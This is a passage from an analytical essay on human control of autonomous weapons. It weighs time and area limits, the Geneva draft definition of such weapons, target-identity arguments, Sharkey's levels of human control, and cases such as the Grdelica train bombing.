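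The same statement weakens the argument that existing law is sufficient. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and its delegate said that the word "must" in the Geneva text applies to each state only to the extent of that state's own obligations. The delegate added that accepting the text did not mean accepting that it reflects settled customary law. The United States has not ratified the Protocol either. Customary law still binds both countries to the basic rules on attacks, but its details are easier to dispute than a treaty's. If a government relies on existing law but reserves its position on what that law contains, other states have little idea what limits its commanders must respect.

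### Whether hard limits could cause harm

Another argument for discretion is that a strict limit might harm the people it is supposed to protect. Suppose the weapon catches up with the truck in a village, with two minutes left on its timer. The operator may feel pressure to strike before the time runs out, when without the limit the weapon could circle until the truck reached open country.

This could happen, but nobody seems to have published a case or a trial in which a time limit had this effect. The outcome also depends on how the limit works. If the weapon can request more time, as the directive allows, the operator can grant it and wait. If the weapon cannot contact the operator, it has to abandon the attack, so the commander loses a target and the village is spared. Extra time would help an unsupervised weapon only if it could detect that the bystanders had gone. Civilians would be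 worse off under the limit mainly if the commander then turned to a cruder weapon.

Work warns that a blanket rule requiring human supervision could lead commanders to use unguided weapons, which cause more collateral damage. His example is a bomb that releases 40 small submunitions, each of which picks out a vehicle within seconds. Requiring a person to permit or abort every attack would take 40 operators. Switching to unguided weapons could greatly reduce accuracy. Half of the American bombs that fell on Germany in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet from their targets, while guided weapons now miss by tens of feet or less. However, Work gives no instance of a commander making the switch because of a rule, and his argument is about compulsory supervision rather than limits on time, distance or area. A weapon that finishes within seconds would satisfy almost any time limit.

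He also cites evidence of human error. An analysis of operations in Afghanistan found that misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused, and that human operators made most of those mistakes. In 1988 the overloaded commanders of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Work thinks better automation might have prevented this. These cases are a reason to doubt that human approval prevents mistakes, and they support giving people better tools for recognising targets. They would support longer searches only if the errors came from having too little time to look, and Work does not describe the causes in enough detail to tell.

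Work's evidence on the size of a search points the other way. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed a small loitering weapon called LOCAAS to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles out, search 62 square miles and destroy anything that matched its library of approved targets. The tests succeeded, but the Pentagon never fielded it. Work explains that Pentagon leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially as the search area or the length of the mission increased. A data link could have solved the problem, but it would have added cost and new vulnerabilities. The decision rested on officials' judgement rather than a measured error rate, but those officials had strong military reasons to want the weapon.

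### Whether a commander's intentions limit anything

LOCAAS also shows that a military can restrain itself without a treaty, but the directive's wording does not guarantee that it will. If a commander intends a weapon to search a whole province for eight hours, a weapon that does so is consistent with the commander's intentions. The clause keeps the weapon within the commander's plan but does not ensure that the plan is reasonable. For that, supporters of the directive can point to testing, legal review and the commander's own responsibility.

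Testing makes the limits less arbitrary. The directive requires weapons to function as anticipated in realistic environments and against enemies who adapt, and testers cannot check this until someone has specified how long and over what area the weapon will operate. *Autonomous weapon policy receives*, a commentary on the 2023 text, argues that requiring weapons to have bounds in time and geography will also lead developers to use training data that fit those bounds. A commander who allows eight hours for a weapon that developers tested for one has gone beyond the evidence that it works. However, a successful test may show only that the weapon stops at the edge of its area, not that the area was small enough, and the Pentagon sets its own thresholds for acceptable risk.

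The reviews are more demanding. Besides a legal review, the directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before fielding. A modified version needs fresh approval if its intended targets or operating environment differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. This should make it difficult to adapt a submarine-hunting weapon for use against trucks in a town without senior officials knowing. Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised weapons that defend bases and ships, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected.

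Reviewers assess a type of weapon and its intended uses, though, and do not check the hours and kilometres that a commander later chooses for one attack. Outsiders also cannot tell how often, if ever, reviewers under the directive have rejected a weapon because it could search for too long. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the review process for any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) urged the Pentagon to make the reviews transparent and to limit the use of waivers. American reviews also do not restrain other countries' forces. Türkiye's delegate said in September that each state should conduct legal reviews in accordance with its own obligations.

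The remaining safeguard is that commanders must answer for the limits they choose. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the June memorandum as placing accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with external regulators. The memorandum's own sentence about commanders' accountability is narrower, since it concerns free speech, surveillance and civil liberties. Even so, superiors and courts do not need a numerical rule to question a commander's choice of eight hours. This works best if the commander recorded the limits and the reasons for them before launch. Otherwise, investigators would have to reconstruct the commander's intentions after the strike, when the commander has an obvious motive to say they covered it.

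Sometimes even a clear record would not settle who is responsible. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The drones could hunt for single tanks without leaving the area that the commander set, but according to the article, this would arguably break the link with the original human judgement. If the drones then struck unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander would be responsible, because the drones would have stayed within the set limits but the formation that the commander chose to attack would no longer exist.

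## The case that the identity of the chosen target is what counts

The drones in that example stayed inside their area and arrived only about twenty minutes after the reconnaissance, but by then the formation the brigade had chosen no longer existed. On a third view, this is the only kind of failure that matters. A person's choice stays meaningful as long as the weapon strikes the object or group that the person chose, whether that takes a minute or a day. Limits on time and area help only by keeping other objects out of the weapon's way.

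An operator whose tracker has followed the chosen ammunition truck without a break for two hours still controls which truck the weapon will hit, while an operator who released a truck-seeking weapon over the same road thirty seconds ago does not. A rule based only on elapsed time would wrongly rank the second operator as having more control.

### The exclusion in paragraph 25

Paragraph 25 of the report that the Geneva group adopted in September 2026 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system. Its opening sentence, which Sari quotes in EJIL: Talk!, covers weapons and other technology that together are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with fatal results, without a human operator intervening. Under sub-paragraph (a), a system still fits this description if people have determined only a set of potential targets or their characteristics, but not if they have determined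 the target itself.

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, traces the second half, a late addition, to 5 March 2026, when the draft first excluded systems for which people choose "the specific target(s)". By June the exclusion applied when those planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets to be engaged by the system". In August the chair suggested putting "specific" before "group" as well, and a delegation told the United Nations meeting on 31 August that this might make the text more precise. Hours before the adoption, the chair put on record the understanding described earlier, that the attackers must themselves have determined the group, and nobody spoke against it.

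The report's measures on duration and geographical scope apply to the systems that paragraph 25 describes, so they do not cover a weapon sent after a chosen truck. The general law on attacks still applies to such a weapon, but the Geneva text sets no separate limit on how long it may take. The ICRC seems content with this. Its own definition already excludes "locking on" to pre-defined targets, and in August it called the draft's description of autonomous weapons "workable and principled" and asked states not to narrow it.

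The exclusion fits a little awkwardly with the rest of the paragraph. The chair insisted that what matters is what a system can do, not what it was designed for. Yet whether the exclusion applies depends on what people did before a particular attack. A missile that can either follow one truck or search for any truck could therefore fall outside the description in one attack and inside it in the next. Lawyers who review the missile before it enters service would have to assume that it will be used to search for any truck, because nobody can yet know what its operators will choose.

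Sari raises a related difficulty in EJIL: Talk!. Earlier drafts spoke of "functionally integrated" components, while the adopted text requires only that they operate together. In a network of sensors and weapons, one part may find a candidate target, another may confirm it and a third may strike it, and these roles can change with the circumstances. Sari concludes that it is not always possible to say in advance which combination makes up the autonomous weapon. The target's identity can also become uncertain in such a network. Suppose one drone's camera marks the truck, a second drone picks it up beyond the barn and a munition launched from somewhere else attacks it. The operator chose the truck that the first camera saw, but whether the munition is pursuing that truck depends on two handovers that the operator may not have watched.

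None of this wording is final. Drafting continues until 2028, and Türkiye's delegate noted in September that the paragraph leaves room for future understandings.

### The dispute over the moment of engagement

Delegates came close to rejecting the pure identity view three days before the adoption. At Brazil's suggestion, the chair had proposed that the exclusion apply only if people had determined the target "and the moment of engagement". A United Nations transcript of 1 September records the argument that followed.

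Israel stated the identity view almost without qualification. Its delegate said the essential question was who determines the target, rather than precisely when someone carries out that decision. On this view, once the people responsible for an attack have settled on a specific target, a human has already made the critical judgement. China had a different objection to requiring a known moment of attack. Its delegate said some weapons designed to wait passively for a target date back to the First World War, and their operators cannot know in advance when they will go off. The requirement would therefore bring many weapons that are not autonomous into the definition.

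Brazil feared the opposite result, that states would use the exclusion to exempt weapons merely because someone had determined a specific target, even if the operators knew nothing about the circumstances of the attack. Norway agreed, and supported a British proposal to replace "moment" with "circumstances". The United States preferred "timing of attack". Singapore then pointed out that nobody can determine the circumstances of an attack, since the weather may change and the enemy may do something unexpected. It suggested that people should "take into account the anticipated circumstances". Brazil thought this wording would defeat the purpose of the amendment.

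An operator can choose a target without knowing the exact second of impact, as Israel says, but Brazil's worry still applies. If the weapon follows the ammunition truck for eight hours and strikes it in a market, it has hit the right truck in a place the operator never considered. Singapore's wording was probably the most anyone could demand of an operator, and it would at least have required some thought about where the truck might go. The chair's explanation on the final evening covered who determines the target but not anticipated circumstances, so that condition may well have dropped out. If so, the text follows Israel on this point and leaves the protection of bystanders to the existing rules on proportionality and precautions.

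### What "selecting" a target means

The case for identity needs an account of when a person, rather than the weapon, has selected the target, and Sari offers the most careful one. To select is to choose between alternatives, which requires several candidates, some criteria and a decision to prefer one candidate. In NATO practice, selection happens over many stages. Political leaders decide which sets of targets planners may consider, analysts locate and describe candidates, and reviewers check that each is a lawful objective. Commanders then rank the approved targets. Immediately before a strike, the unit carrying it out must confirm that what it is about to strike is the approved target, a step called "positive identification".

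Even a highly autonomous weapon takes over only the last part of this sequence. Sari thinks it is unrealistic, for now, to expect a deployed weapon to perform all of it. At the other extreme, people send a weapon against one preselected target. A bomb that flies to given coordinates does not select a target, and a missile fired at a known radar uses the radar's emissions only to improve its aim.

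Whether a weapon that homes on radar emissions selects its own target depends on whether a person had a particular radar in mind. The American HARM missile does not select its target when it is fired at a radar that someone has already identified. An operator can launch the Israeli Harpy into an area without knowing where any radar is, and the Harpy then circles, compares the signals it receives with a library of hostile signatures and dives on a match. Sari adds in a footnote that a homing weapon moves towards the Harpy's category if its users widen its release settings so that it may accept any member of a class within a search area. They need not change anything else in the weapon.

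Mines fit this account badly. Sari classes them as weapons that do not select targets, because a typical mine only reacts and does not compare anything. The ICRC counts them as autonomous weapons. Sari's usage is defensible as an analysis of the verb "select", but it cannot serve as the identity test, because no person chose the particular lorry that sets off a mine. To show that a choice was meaningful, one has to show that a person selected the object, not just that the machine didn't.

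Sari's account of the duty to verify targets gives the identity view firmer legal support. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari's summary of the paper, divides the duty into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding what the object is in law, and "individuation", or confirming that this object is the one the weapon will strike. The duty concerns the particular vehicle, so it is not enough to know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives. Someone must also establish whether the vehicle a sensor has just found is a launcher or a civilian van. A person who has preselected the vehicle can finish all four tasks before launch, but if the weapon is to find a launcher for itself, individuation has to wait until it has found something.

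Sari uses this to object to the ICRC, which wants users to be satisfied at activation that every possible strike would be lawful. Sari argues that no limit on time or area, however strict, lets the user complete this duty at activation, because there is no particular object to verify yet. This goes too far as a general claim. If the limits are so tight that only one object could trigger the weapon, and the user has seen and checked that object, then the user has picked out a particular target by means of the limits. The ICRC's approach and the identity view lead to the same result in that case, and the legal texts about homing weapons rely on it.

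### When the sensor begins to look

US Directive 3000.09 exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review and defines them as those "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Some of these weapons cannot yet detect the target at launch. The first version of the directive, in 2012, included "lock-on-after-launch" munitions, which find the target with their own sensor on the way, if the force's procedures maximized the chance that only the chosen targets would be in the sensor's view when it switched on. In a 2025 statement to the Geneva group, quoted by Sari, the United States similarly said that operators generally fire such a weapon when they expect it to find and lock on to the intended target.

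These texts share an underlying condition that when the weapon starts searching, only the chosen object should be able to meet its target criteria. If this holds, the quality of the sensor hardly matters, and a crude seeker that accepts any warm vehicle will still hit the right truck on an otherwise empty road. If other objects also meet the criteria, the weapon will have to select among them, and the operator who had one truck in mind has in effect given it a class of objects and an area. The American wording is weaker than this condition because it refers to likelihood and expectation and gives no figure.

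The condition brings back the limits that the identity view seemed to do without. Suppose the operator loses sight of the truck for *t* minutes before the weapon's sensor opens. The truck may have stopped at once or driven on at a speed of *v* kilometres a minute, so the sensor has to search a stretch of *v* × *t* kilometres. Let each kilometre hold *d* look-alikes on average, spaced at random. The chance that the stretch contains none of them is then e^(−*dvt*). To keep that chance at or above some level *p*, the gap must satisfy

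*t* ≤ ln(1/*p*) / (*d* × *v*).

The busy road described earlier had two vehicles per kilometre, moving at a kilometre a minute. If one vehicle in ten is a truck of the same make as the target, there are 0.2 look-alikes per kilometre. After a blind gap of one minute, the sensor has an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one other such truck in the stretch it searches. After ten minutes, the chance is 86 per cent. For the operator to be 95 per cent sure of having no look-alike in view, the gap can last about 15 seconds and the search can cover about 260 metres. On a mountain road with one such truck every 500 kilometres, the same standard allows a gap of nearly 26 minutes. These figures are invented, and real trucks bunch together, but the same kind of result should hold quite generally. Once somebody specifies how sure the operator has to be, a requirement about identity becomes a maximum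 time and a maximum area.

However, this is a different kind of time limit from the one the ICRC proposes. The clock starts when someone or something last had the truck in sight, regardless of when the truck was designated. A tracker that never loses the truck keeps resetting the clock, so two hours of unbroken tracking can pass the test, while losing sight of the truck behind a hill for half a minute fails it. A weapon that loses its target and searches for it again must meet the condition afresh for whatever is then in view.

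A more discerning sensor also relaxes the limit, because it reduces *d*. In the September debate, Norway's delegate gave an enemy vehicle with a particular licence plate as an example of a specific target. If a weapon could read the plate, *d* would be almost zero and the truck would be as recognisable the next day as it was at launch. The identity view looks strongest in this example, but so does the case that identity is not enough, because by the next day the army may have returned the truck to a farmer. Sari notes that the ICRC endorses a study by the International Law Association which rejects classifying objects in advance because this would negate the duty "to continually validate" what a proposed target is. Sari uses the passage against the ICRC, but it applies equally to a preselected truck. An operator who finished all four verification tasks before launch will have to repeat at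 least one if the flight is long enough for the truck's use to change.

### How a group turns into a class

The other weak point is the word "group". If the attackers may choose a group and leave the weapon to pick its members, how much they have chosen depends on how narrowly they described the group. "The four trucks that left the depot at noon" is a group. "The trucks supplying the northern front" sounds like one too, but nobody has seen all of them, and a weapon could find them only by their general appearance. A commander could still say that the personnel had "determined" either group.

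The chair's understanding offers a partial answer, because a category falls outside the exclusion if the system itself decides which objects within it to identify, select and engage. In the depot example, this depends on what the operator gave the weapon. If the operator gave it the tracks of four particular trucks, people have decided which trucks are in the category. If it received only a picture of a canvas-sided truck and a boundary on the map, the software decides, whatever the written order said.

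An older American design shows why this answer is incomplete. Work's 2021 paper for CNAS describes munitions meant for "specific groups of concentrated targets" that operators have selected. One version of the Army Tactical Missile System was to carry six submunitions up to 190 miles and release them over the group, where each would search for an armoured vehicle and attack it. No person would have chosen the individual vehicles. Each submunition would have relied on a general description, as a weapon that searches for a class of target does. Under the American definition the weapon can still count as semi-autonomous, because people chose the group. That is reasonable only if, when the submunitions begin to search, there is no armoured vehicle outside the group within their reach, and nothing resembling one. The same condition applies to a single truck. For a formation 190 miles away, meeting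 it depends on how far the vehicles can travel during the flight and who else uses the same ground.

Norway's delegate proposed a stricter reading, in which a specific group has a clear common identity because its members are together in space and time, such as "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road". Enemy combatants A, B and C in different parts of the battlefield would not qualify, even if the operator had picked out each of them. Excluding them seems too strict. If three trucks have each been tracked without a break, they are three specific targets, and the operator knows more about them than about the members of a convoy that nobody has examined one by one. Israel's delegate, who spoke of "specific targets" in the plural, would presumably have excluded such a case from the definition.

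But the Norwegian reading has one clear advantage in that it settles when a group stops existing. Under it, a convoy exists because its vehicles are together, so it stops existing when they scatter. Drones that then hunt the tanks one by one are searching for a class of target, and the limits on autonomous weapons should apply to them. The chair gave "a particular formation" as an example but did not say what happens once the formation breaks up. A state could therefore argue that its personnel had determined the formation at noon and that the scattered tanks still belonged to it at dusk.

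The legal reasoning behind the group exclusion also fits it poorly. The Lieber Institute argues for keeping the exclusion because it draws the line at the determination of the specific target, where the duty to verify also applies. That justifies excluding a weapon sent after one truck, but not obviously one that chooses among forty vehicles in a column, since that weapon picks out the specific target itself, which Sari treats as the mark of autonomous selection. The difference is harmless if every vehicle in the column is a lawful target. But if one is a military ambulance, choosing the column does not settle whether the ambulance may be hit, and neither does a submunition that accepts any large vehicle, so someone must have looked at each vehicle before launch. That is feasible for four trucks leaving a depot, but much less so for a long column that civilian cars keep joining as it drives.

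## The case for human approval at the moment of attack

An officer who checks every vehicle in a column at noon cannot know which cars will have joined it by one o'clock. On the fourth view, any attack that a weapon carries out after its last contact with a person has the same problem. Tight limits reduce what can go wrong, and a good tracker keeps the weapon on the chosen truck, but a person still has to look at the truck and the people around it just before the weapon strikes. The ICRC would accept a judgement at activation if the limits were tight enough, but supporters of approval at the moment of attack think activation is too early.

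Those who favour human approval at the moment of attack can accept longer searches. With the traffic assumed earlier, a weapon searching five kilometres of road for eight hours would request approval to strike a truck of the right make about every five minutes, and its operator could consider each one. If the weapon struck without approval, even a ten-minute search would be unacceptable.

### Sharkey's levels of control

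In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Noel Sharkey (2018) adapted a five-level scale from research on how people supervise machines. The description of level 1 repeats almost word for word the 2014 standard of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Sharkey chaired. The examples in the last column apply the levels to the ammunition truck.

| Level | What the person does | Sharkey's verdict | On the road |
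|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal | The operator finds the truck, studies it and orders the strike |
| 2 | Chooses from a list of targets that a program supplies | Acceptable if there is time to deliberate | Software lists six trucks and the operator picks one |
| 3 | Approves or refuses a target that the program selected | Unacceptable | Software picks one truck and waits for a yes |
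| 4 | Has a limited time to veto the attack | Unacceptable | Software picks one truck and strikes unless the operator objects within ten seconds |
| 5 | Plays no part in selecting or attacking the target | Unacceptable | The weapon strikes the first truck that fits its profile |

A weapon with a timer and a boundary, but no link to an operator, is at level 5. Cutting its search from ten minutes to one makes a mistake less likely but leaves the weapon at level 5, because the levels depend on who decides about the particular target. Adding a link through which the operator can veto a strike moves it only to level 4.

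Sharkey rejects levels 3 and 4 because of how people think under pressure. Slow, deliberate reasoning needs attention, and stress or hurry easily disrupts it. People then fall back on fast, automatic reasoning, and they tend to ignore ambiguity, accept suggestions and overlook missing information. In Sharkey's example, an observer who sees people loading muckrakes onto a truck may conclude that they are loading rifles. In an experiment that Sharkey cites, people supervised Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight through a computer interface. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, those working at level 3 became significantly less accurate. Level 4 adds time pressure, and the attack goes ahead by default. Sharkey considers that default contrary to the law's presumptions in favour of civilians.

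The difference between levels 2 and 3 is smaller than the verdicts on them suggest. A list with one truck on it is hardly different from a request to approve that truck, and Sharkey accepts that people are tempted to take the top entry on a ranked list. The time available and the operator's own view of the scene probably matter more than whether the software offers one target or six.

The meaning of "the moment of attack" is also not entirely clear. Sharkey wants the commander to be able to react to changes that occur after planning and to abort quickly. A missile that flies to a truck for one minute without a communications link doesn't meet this requirement, even if a person chose the truck.

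### The three roles of the human

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), the international lawyer Amoroso and the philosopher of science Tamburrini use a slightly modified version of Sharkey's scale. They are more lenient about the missile, and place most weapons that lock on to a preselected target at level 1. They begin by identifying three roles that need a human.

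The human is a "fail-safe actor" who catches errors that the machine's own safeguards miss. In tests designed to fool them, image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors no attentive person would make. A weapon could therefore make fewer mistakes than soldiers on average and still make a disastrous one that a soldier would have avoided. Amoroso and Tamburrini also cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be a false alarm.

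The human is also an "accountability attractor", someone a court can hold responsible. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge. If a weapon picks its own target long after launch, the commander, the programmers and the manufacturer can all argue that nobody could have foreseen the result. Compensation from the state would not solve this problem, because it pays for the damage without punishing anyone.

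A long delay between order and attack can weaken a commander's control over the outcome. On an account that Amoroso and Tamburrini take from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, a commander controls an outcome if giving the order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and withholding the order would prevent it. To claim such control, the commander must be confident that the battlefield still resembles what they assumed when giving the order. One version of the Harpy, the radar-hunting weapon described earlier, can circle for up to nine hours, during which the enemy may move a radar next to a school. A shorter time limit gives the commander better grounds for confidence, so it supports accountability and, to some extent, helps prevent errors.

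Tight limits on time, distance and area do nothing for the third role of human control, "moral agency enactor". Amoroso and Tamburrini hold that respect for human dignity requires a moral agent to decide whether a person lives or dies. A soldier killed in the weapon's second minute of searching was no more chosen by a human than one killed in its eighth hour. The philosopher Susanne Burri disagrees, arguing that such a weapon shows no more disrespect than a lion hunting its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that her argument reduces a moral decision to a check on whether the target is legitimate.

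Someone who sides with Burri could be satisfied with sufficiently tight limits, since these already help with errors and accountability. The dignity argument, by contrast, requires a human decision about each target. But a decision made at a screen may not fully meet that requirement. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that computer interfaces can act as a "moral buffer" between people and the consequences of their actions. She cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which 70 per cent of participants refused to give electric shocks to someone they could see, but only 35 per cent refused when the person was out of sight.

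### A strict default with agreed exceptions

Amoroso and Tamburrini would require level 1 or 2 for every weapon unless states had agreed internationally on an exception. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, their earlier report, specifies that states should write each exception for particular types and models of weapon and particular uses. Each exception is an "if-then" rule whose first half describes what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works, and whose second half sets the minimum level of control.

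They suggest level 3 for targets that people selected during planning, where the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. Level 3 could also be enough for attacks on people or crewed vehicles in places without civilians, such as deserts or the high seas, though a person would still check whether anyone there was wounded or surrendering. Level 4 would be available only for defences against objects such as incoming shells and missiles. A weapon's ability to circle in search of targets, learn or operate in a swarm counts in favour of level 1 or 2.

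Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal differs from the ICRC's mainly in its default. They would forbid any use of autonomous weapons that states had not specifically agreed to allow, whereas the ICRC would prohibit some autonomous weapons and permit the rest under restrictions.

Limits on time and area could be among the conditions for letting software select targets. States might agree, for instance, that an operator may approve targets the software selects if a named weapon attacks only uncrewed radars, inside a marked stretch of empty desert, for no more than thirty minutes. Under this hypothetical rule, the operator would have less to do but would still approve every strike.

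Limits could replace that approval only in a very narrow case. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider level 5 incompatible with meaningful control unless the space and time are "so severely circumscribed" that the targeting decision is reliably traceable to a person. They would accept a salvo of missiles that divide a specific line of tanks among themselves. They would not accept the British Brimstone missile when it searches a "kill box" an operator has drawn. Brimstone cannot circle and wait, so the operator must already believe there are targets in the box, but the missile still selects among them.

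An early version of Brimstone could work only autonomously, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently requested a modification that let a person select the target with a laser. Amoroso and Tamburrini take this as evidence that even the weapon's users doubted it was acceptable. It equally supports the view that commanders can be trusted to restrict themselves.

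Neither version of the proposal gives numerical limits for "severely circumscribed". Judging by the look-alike calculation in the previous section, a limit of ten minutes and five kilometres on a busy road would be far too loose to qualify.

Requiring human approval by default is hardest to defend at sea. A deep-water mine such as CAPTOR cannot receive approval when it attacks, so it would probably be unlawful under this scheme, even if its long wait poses little danger to civilians. Supporters could accept this result and argue that the crew of a targeted submarine also have a claim to a human decision, but that defence depends entirely on the dignity argument.

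### Jammed links and defences that react in seconds

The main practical objection is that an operator cannot approve a strike if an enemy has cut the link. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls this the strongest operational case for autonomy, because a weapon that depends on its operator may become useless when contact is lost. But the paper also points out that an unintended attack is most dangerous when the link is cut, because nobody can call the weapon back.

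One reply is that a weapon that loses contact with its operator should abort. Amoroso and Tamburrini quote a standard, proposed by the legal scholar Thompson Chengeta, under which a person must decide in real time and the weapon cannot proceed without the operator's authorisation. A jammer would then protect every target within its range, including lawful ones. How much a force would lose depends on what counts as authorisation. If choosing the truck before launch is enough, as Amoroso and Tamburrini allow, the force could still use weapons locked on to chosen targets and would lose only the ability to search for new ones. ARI also quotes Scharre's observation that people need only authorise a weapon's targets, which should require less contact than steering it.

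A compromise would let the weapon complete a strike that the operator had already approved, but only for a short time after the link failed. The time allowed would depend on what the operator last saw. Suppose the final picture showed 500 metres of empty road ahead of the truck. If the truck and an oncoming bus just out of view were each travelling at a kilometre a minute, they would meet after 15 seconds. Beyond that time, the operator's approval no longer accounts for who might be beside the truck, even if the tracker has never lost it.

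Some defences act too fast for a person to approve each attack. ICIP's *Losing control of our humanity* (2014) notes that systems such as Israel's Iron Dome detect, evaluate and respond within seconds, so operators can do little except switch them on and off. An article in War on the Rocks says ship self-defence can work less well with a human in the loop than without one. Amoroso and Tamburrini largely concede the point. Their earlier report suggests a special regime for split-second defences, with displays that use colour to show how closely an incoming object resembles a known projectile.

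This concession barely weakens the argument as long as the targets are shells and missiles, which carry nobody, but air defences also fire at crewed aircraft, sometimes by mistake. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) argue that the concession has also had wider effects. They say that decades of practice with air defences have shaped ideas of how much human control is appropriate, without public debate, and that the operator's part in specific targeting decisions has become essentially meaningless.

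### How long people need, and whether they cancel

ARI wants the US Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. The rule would not apply to time-critical defences, and commanders could waive it if they notified Congress. National commanders would therefore grant many of the exceptions that Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow only by international agreement.

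According to ARI, people need about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven. These figures appear to come from a laboratory study of how quickly drivers in automated cars grasp the traffic around them. A driver only has to see where the other cars are, while an operator must also judge whether the truck is still a military objective and whether a strike would cause excessive harm, which surely takes longer. ARI also says that when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, the difference between automatic and manual operation becomes meaningless. Five seconds is therefore a weak safeguard even by ARI's account, and ARI presents it as a necessary minimum that cannot guarantee good judgement.

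The ten-second figure comes from the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew. Cummings reports that operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, but also lacked training and had displays that were confusing and often incorrect. After the Tornado was lost, the army kept launchers on standby so that firing would need a deliberate human step. According to ARI, an officer then ordered launchers made ready, either not knowing or forgetting that this would start an engagement automatically. More time to veto would not have corrected that mistake.

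A requirement for approval can also weaken in use. Bode and Watts found that when an air-defence system works at machine speed, approval at level 3 becomes in practice a time-limited veto at level 4. People also do not reliably object when they could. In an experiment that Cummings describes, 39 of 40 participants made errors by following incorrect computer instructions, although contrary evidence was available for them to check. Participants were watching gauges, not selecting targets, so the proportion may not apply to weapons. In another experiment, people who had to justify their decisions in simulated flights made fewer such errors and performed better overall. This suggests that armed forces could make approval more than a formality if operators have time to check and expect to have to explain their decisions.

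Armed forces do not seem to publish how often operators refuse or cancel a strike. The known cases are a poor guide because a mistaken shootdown leads to an inquiry, while a cancelled strike usually leaves no public trace. Amoroso and Tamburrini favour a proposal to make states record each engagement and give the records to a treaty body if there is sufficient evidence of illegal autonomous operation. If states also recorded refusals and how long each decision took, investigators could tell an operator who weighs each strike from one who approves them all.

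## How quickly the facts behind a designation change

The facts behind a strike can change after an operator has carefully weighed and approved it but before the weapon arrives. How often this happens matters to all four positions. An operator can safely make a judgement early if it will stay correct for hours, but not if it will stay correct for only seconds, however well the weapon follows its target. The law does not specify how far in advance people may make the required evaluations, and *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists this among the questions that states still have to answer.

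### The duty to cancel or suspend

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to call off or pause an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Unlike the preceding sub-paragraph, which addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", this one does not specify who must act. This suggests that it binds anyone who can still stop the attack, including a pilot who had no part in planning it.

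On its own, the rule does not require anyone to keep checking the target. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, writes that if time passes between the planning and the attack, attackers must update their information to check that the nature of the target has not changed. He does not say how much time must pass before this duty applies.

Once a weapon is beyond recall, the duty cannot protect the people that weapon is about to hit. The duty still applies to the next weapon, and it can affect which weapon is used first, since the law may favour one that people can still stop. The ICRC wants any weapon that nobody can interrupt to be able to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup that switches it off once it no longer serves its military purpose. Such a mechanism would end a search that had gone on too long, but would not protect a bus that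 pulled up beside the target in the second minute.

### The train at Grdelica

On 12 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an aircraft released a guided bomb at a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. A five-carriage passenger train ran onto the bridge while the bomb was in flight, and the bomb cut one carriage in half. The crew then released a second bomb, which also hit part of the train. A committee reviewing the campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) reported at least ten deaths. Human Rights Watch's *Civilian Deaths in the NATO Air Campaign* (2000) counted 20.

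People disagree about how long the crew had to react. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, said the pilot saw a flash of movement with "less than a second to go" and could no longer divert the bomb. Ekkehard Wenz, who wrote a technical report on the cockpit video, argued that events unfolded more slowly than the video suggested. The committee concluded that even on Wenz's estimate, whoever was guiding the bomb probably had less than 7 or 8 seconds, while flying in a fast aircraft and doing several other things. The cross hairs had stayed on the bridge, and the train came into the picture only after the crew released the bomb.

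At a kilometre a minute, a train covers about 130 metres in eight seconds. Wenz put the bridge's length at about 50 metres, so the crew could have seen the train coming in good time only if their image showed a long stretch of track on either side.

The committee considered the bridge a lawful target, and it was correctly identified. Only the estimate of who would be harmed went out of date, within seconds. The case therefore counts against the view that hitting the chosen object is enough. It also gives little support to time limits, because a limit in minutes would not have caught the change. It does support the demand that people be able to abort quickly, which is one part of the argument for human approval. But a person was watching this bomb on a screen almost until it landed, so the case also shows how little a human observer may add without a wide enough view and a way to divert the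 weapon late. Planners could have done more beforehand, since a train on a railway bridge is foreseeable.

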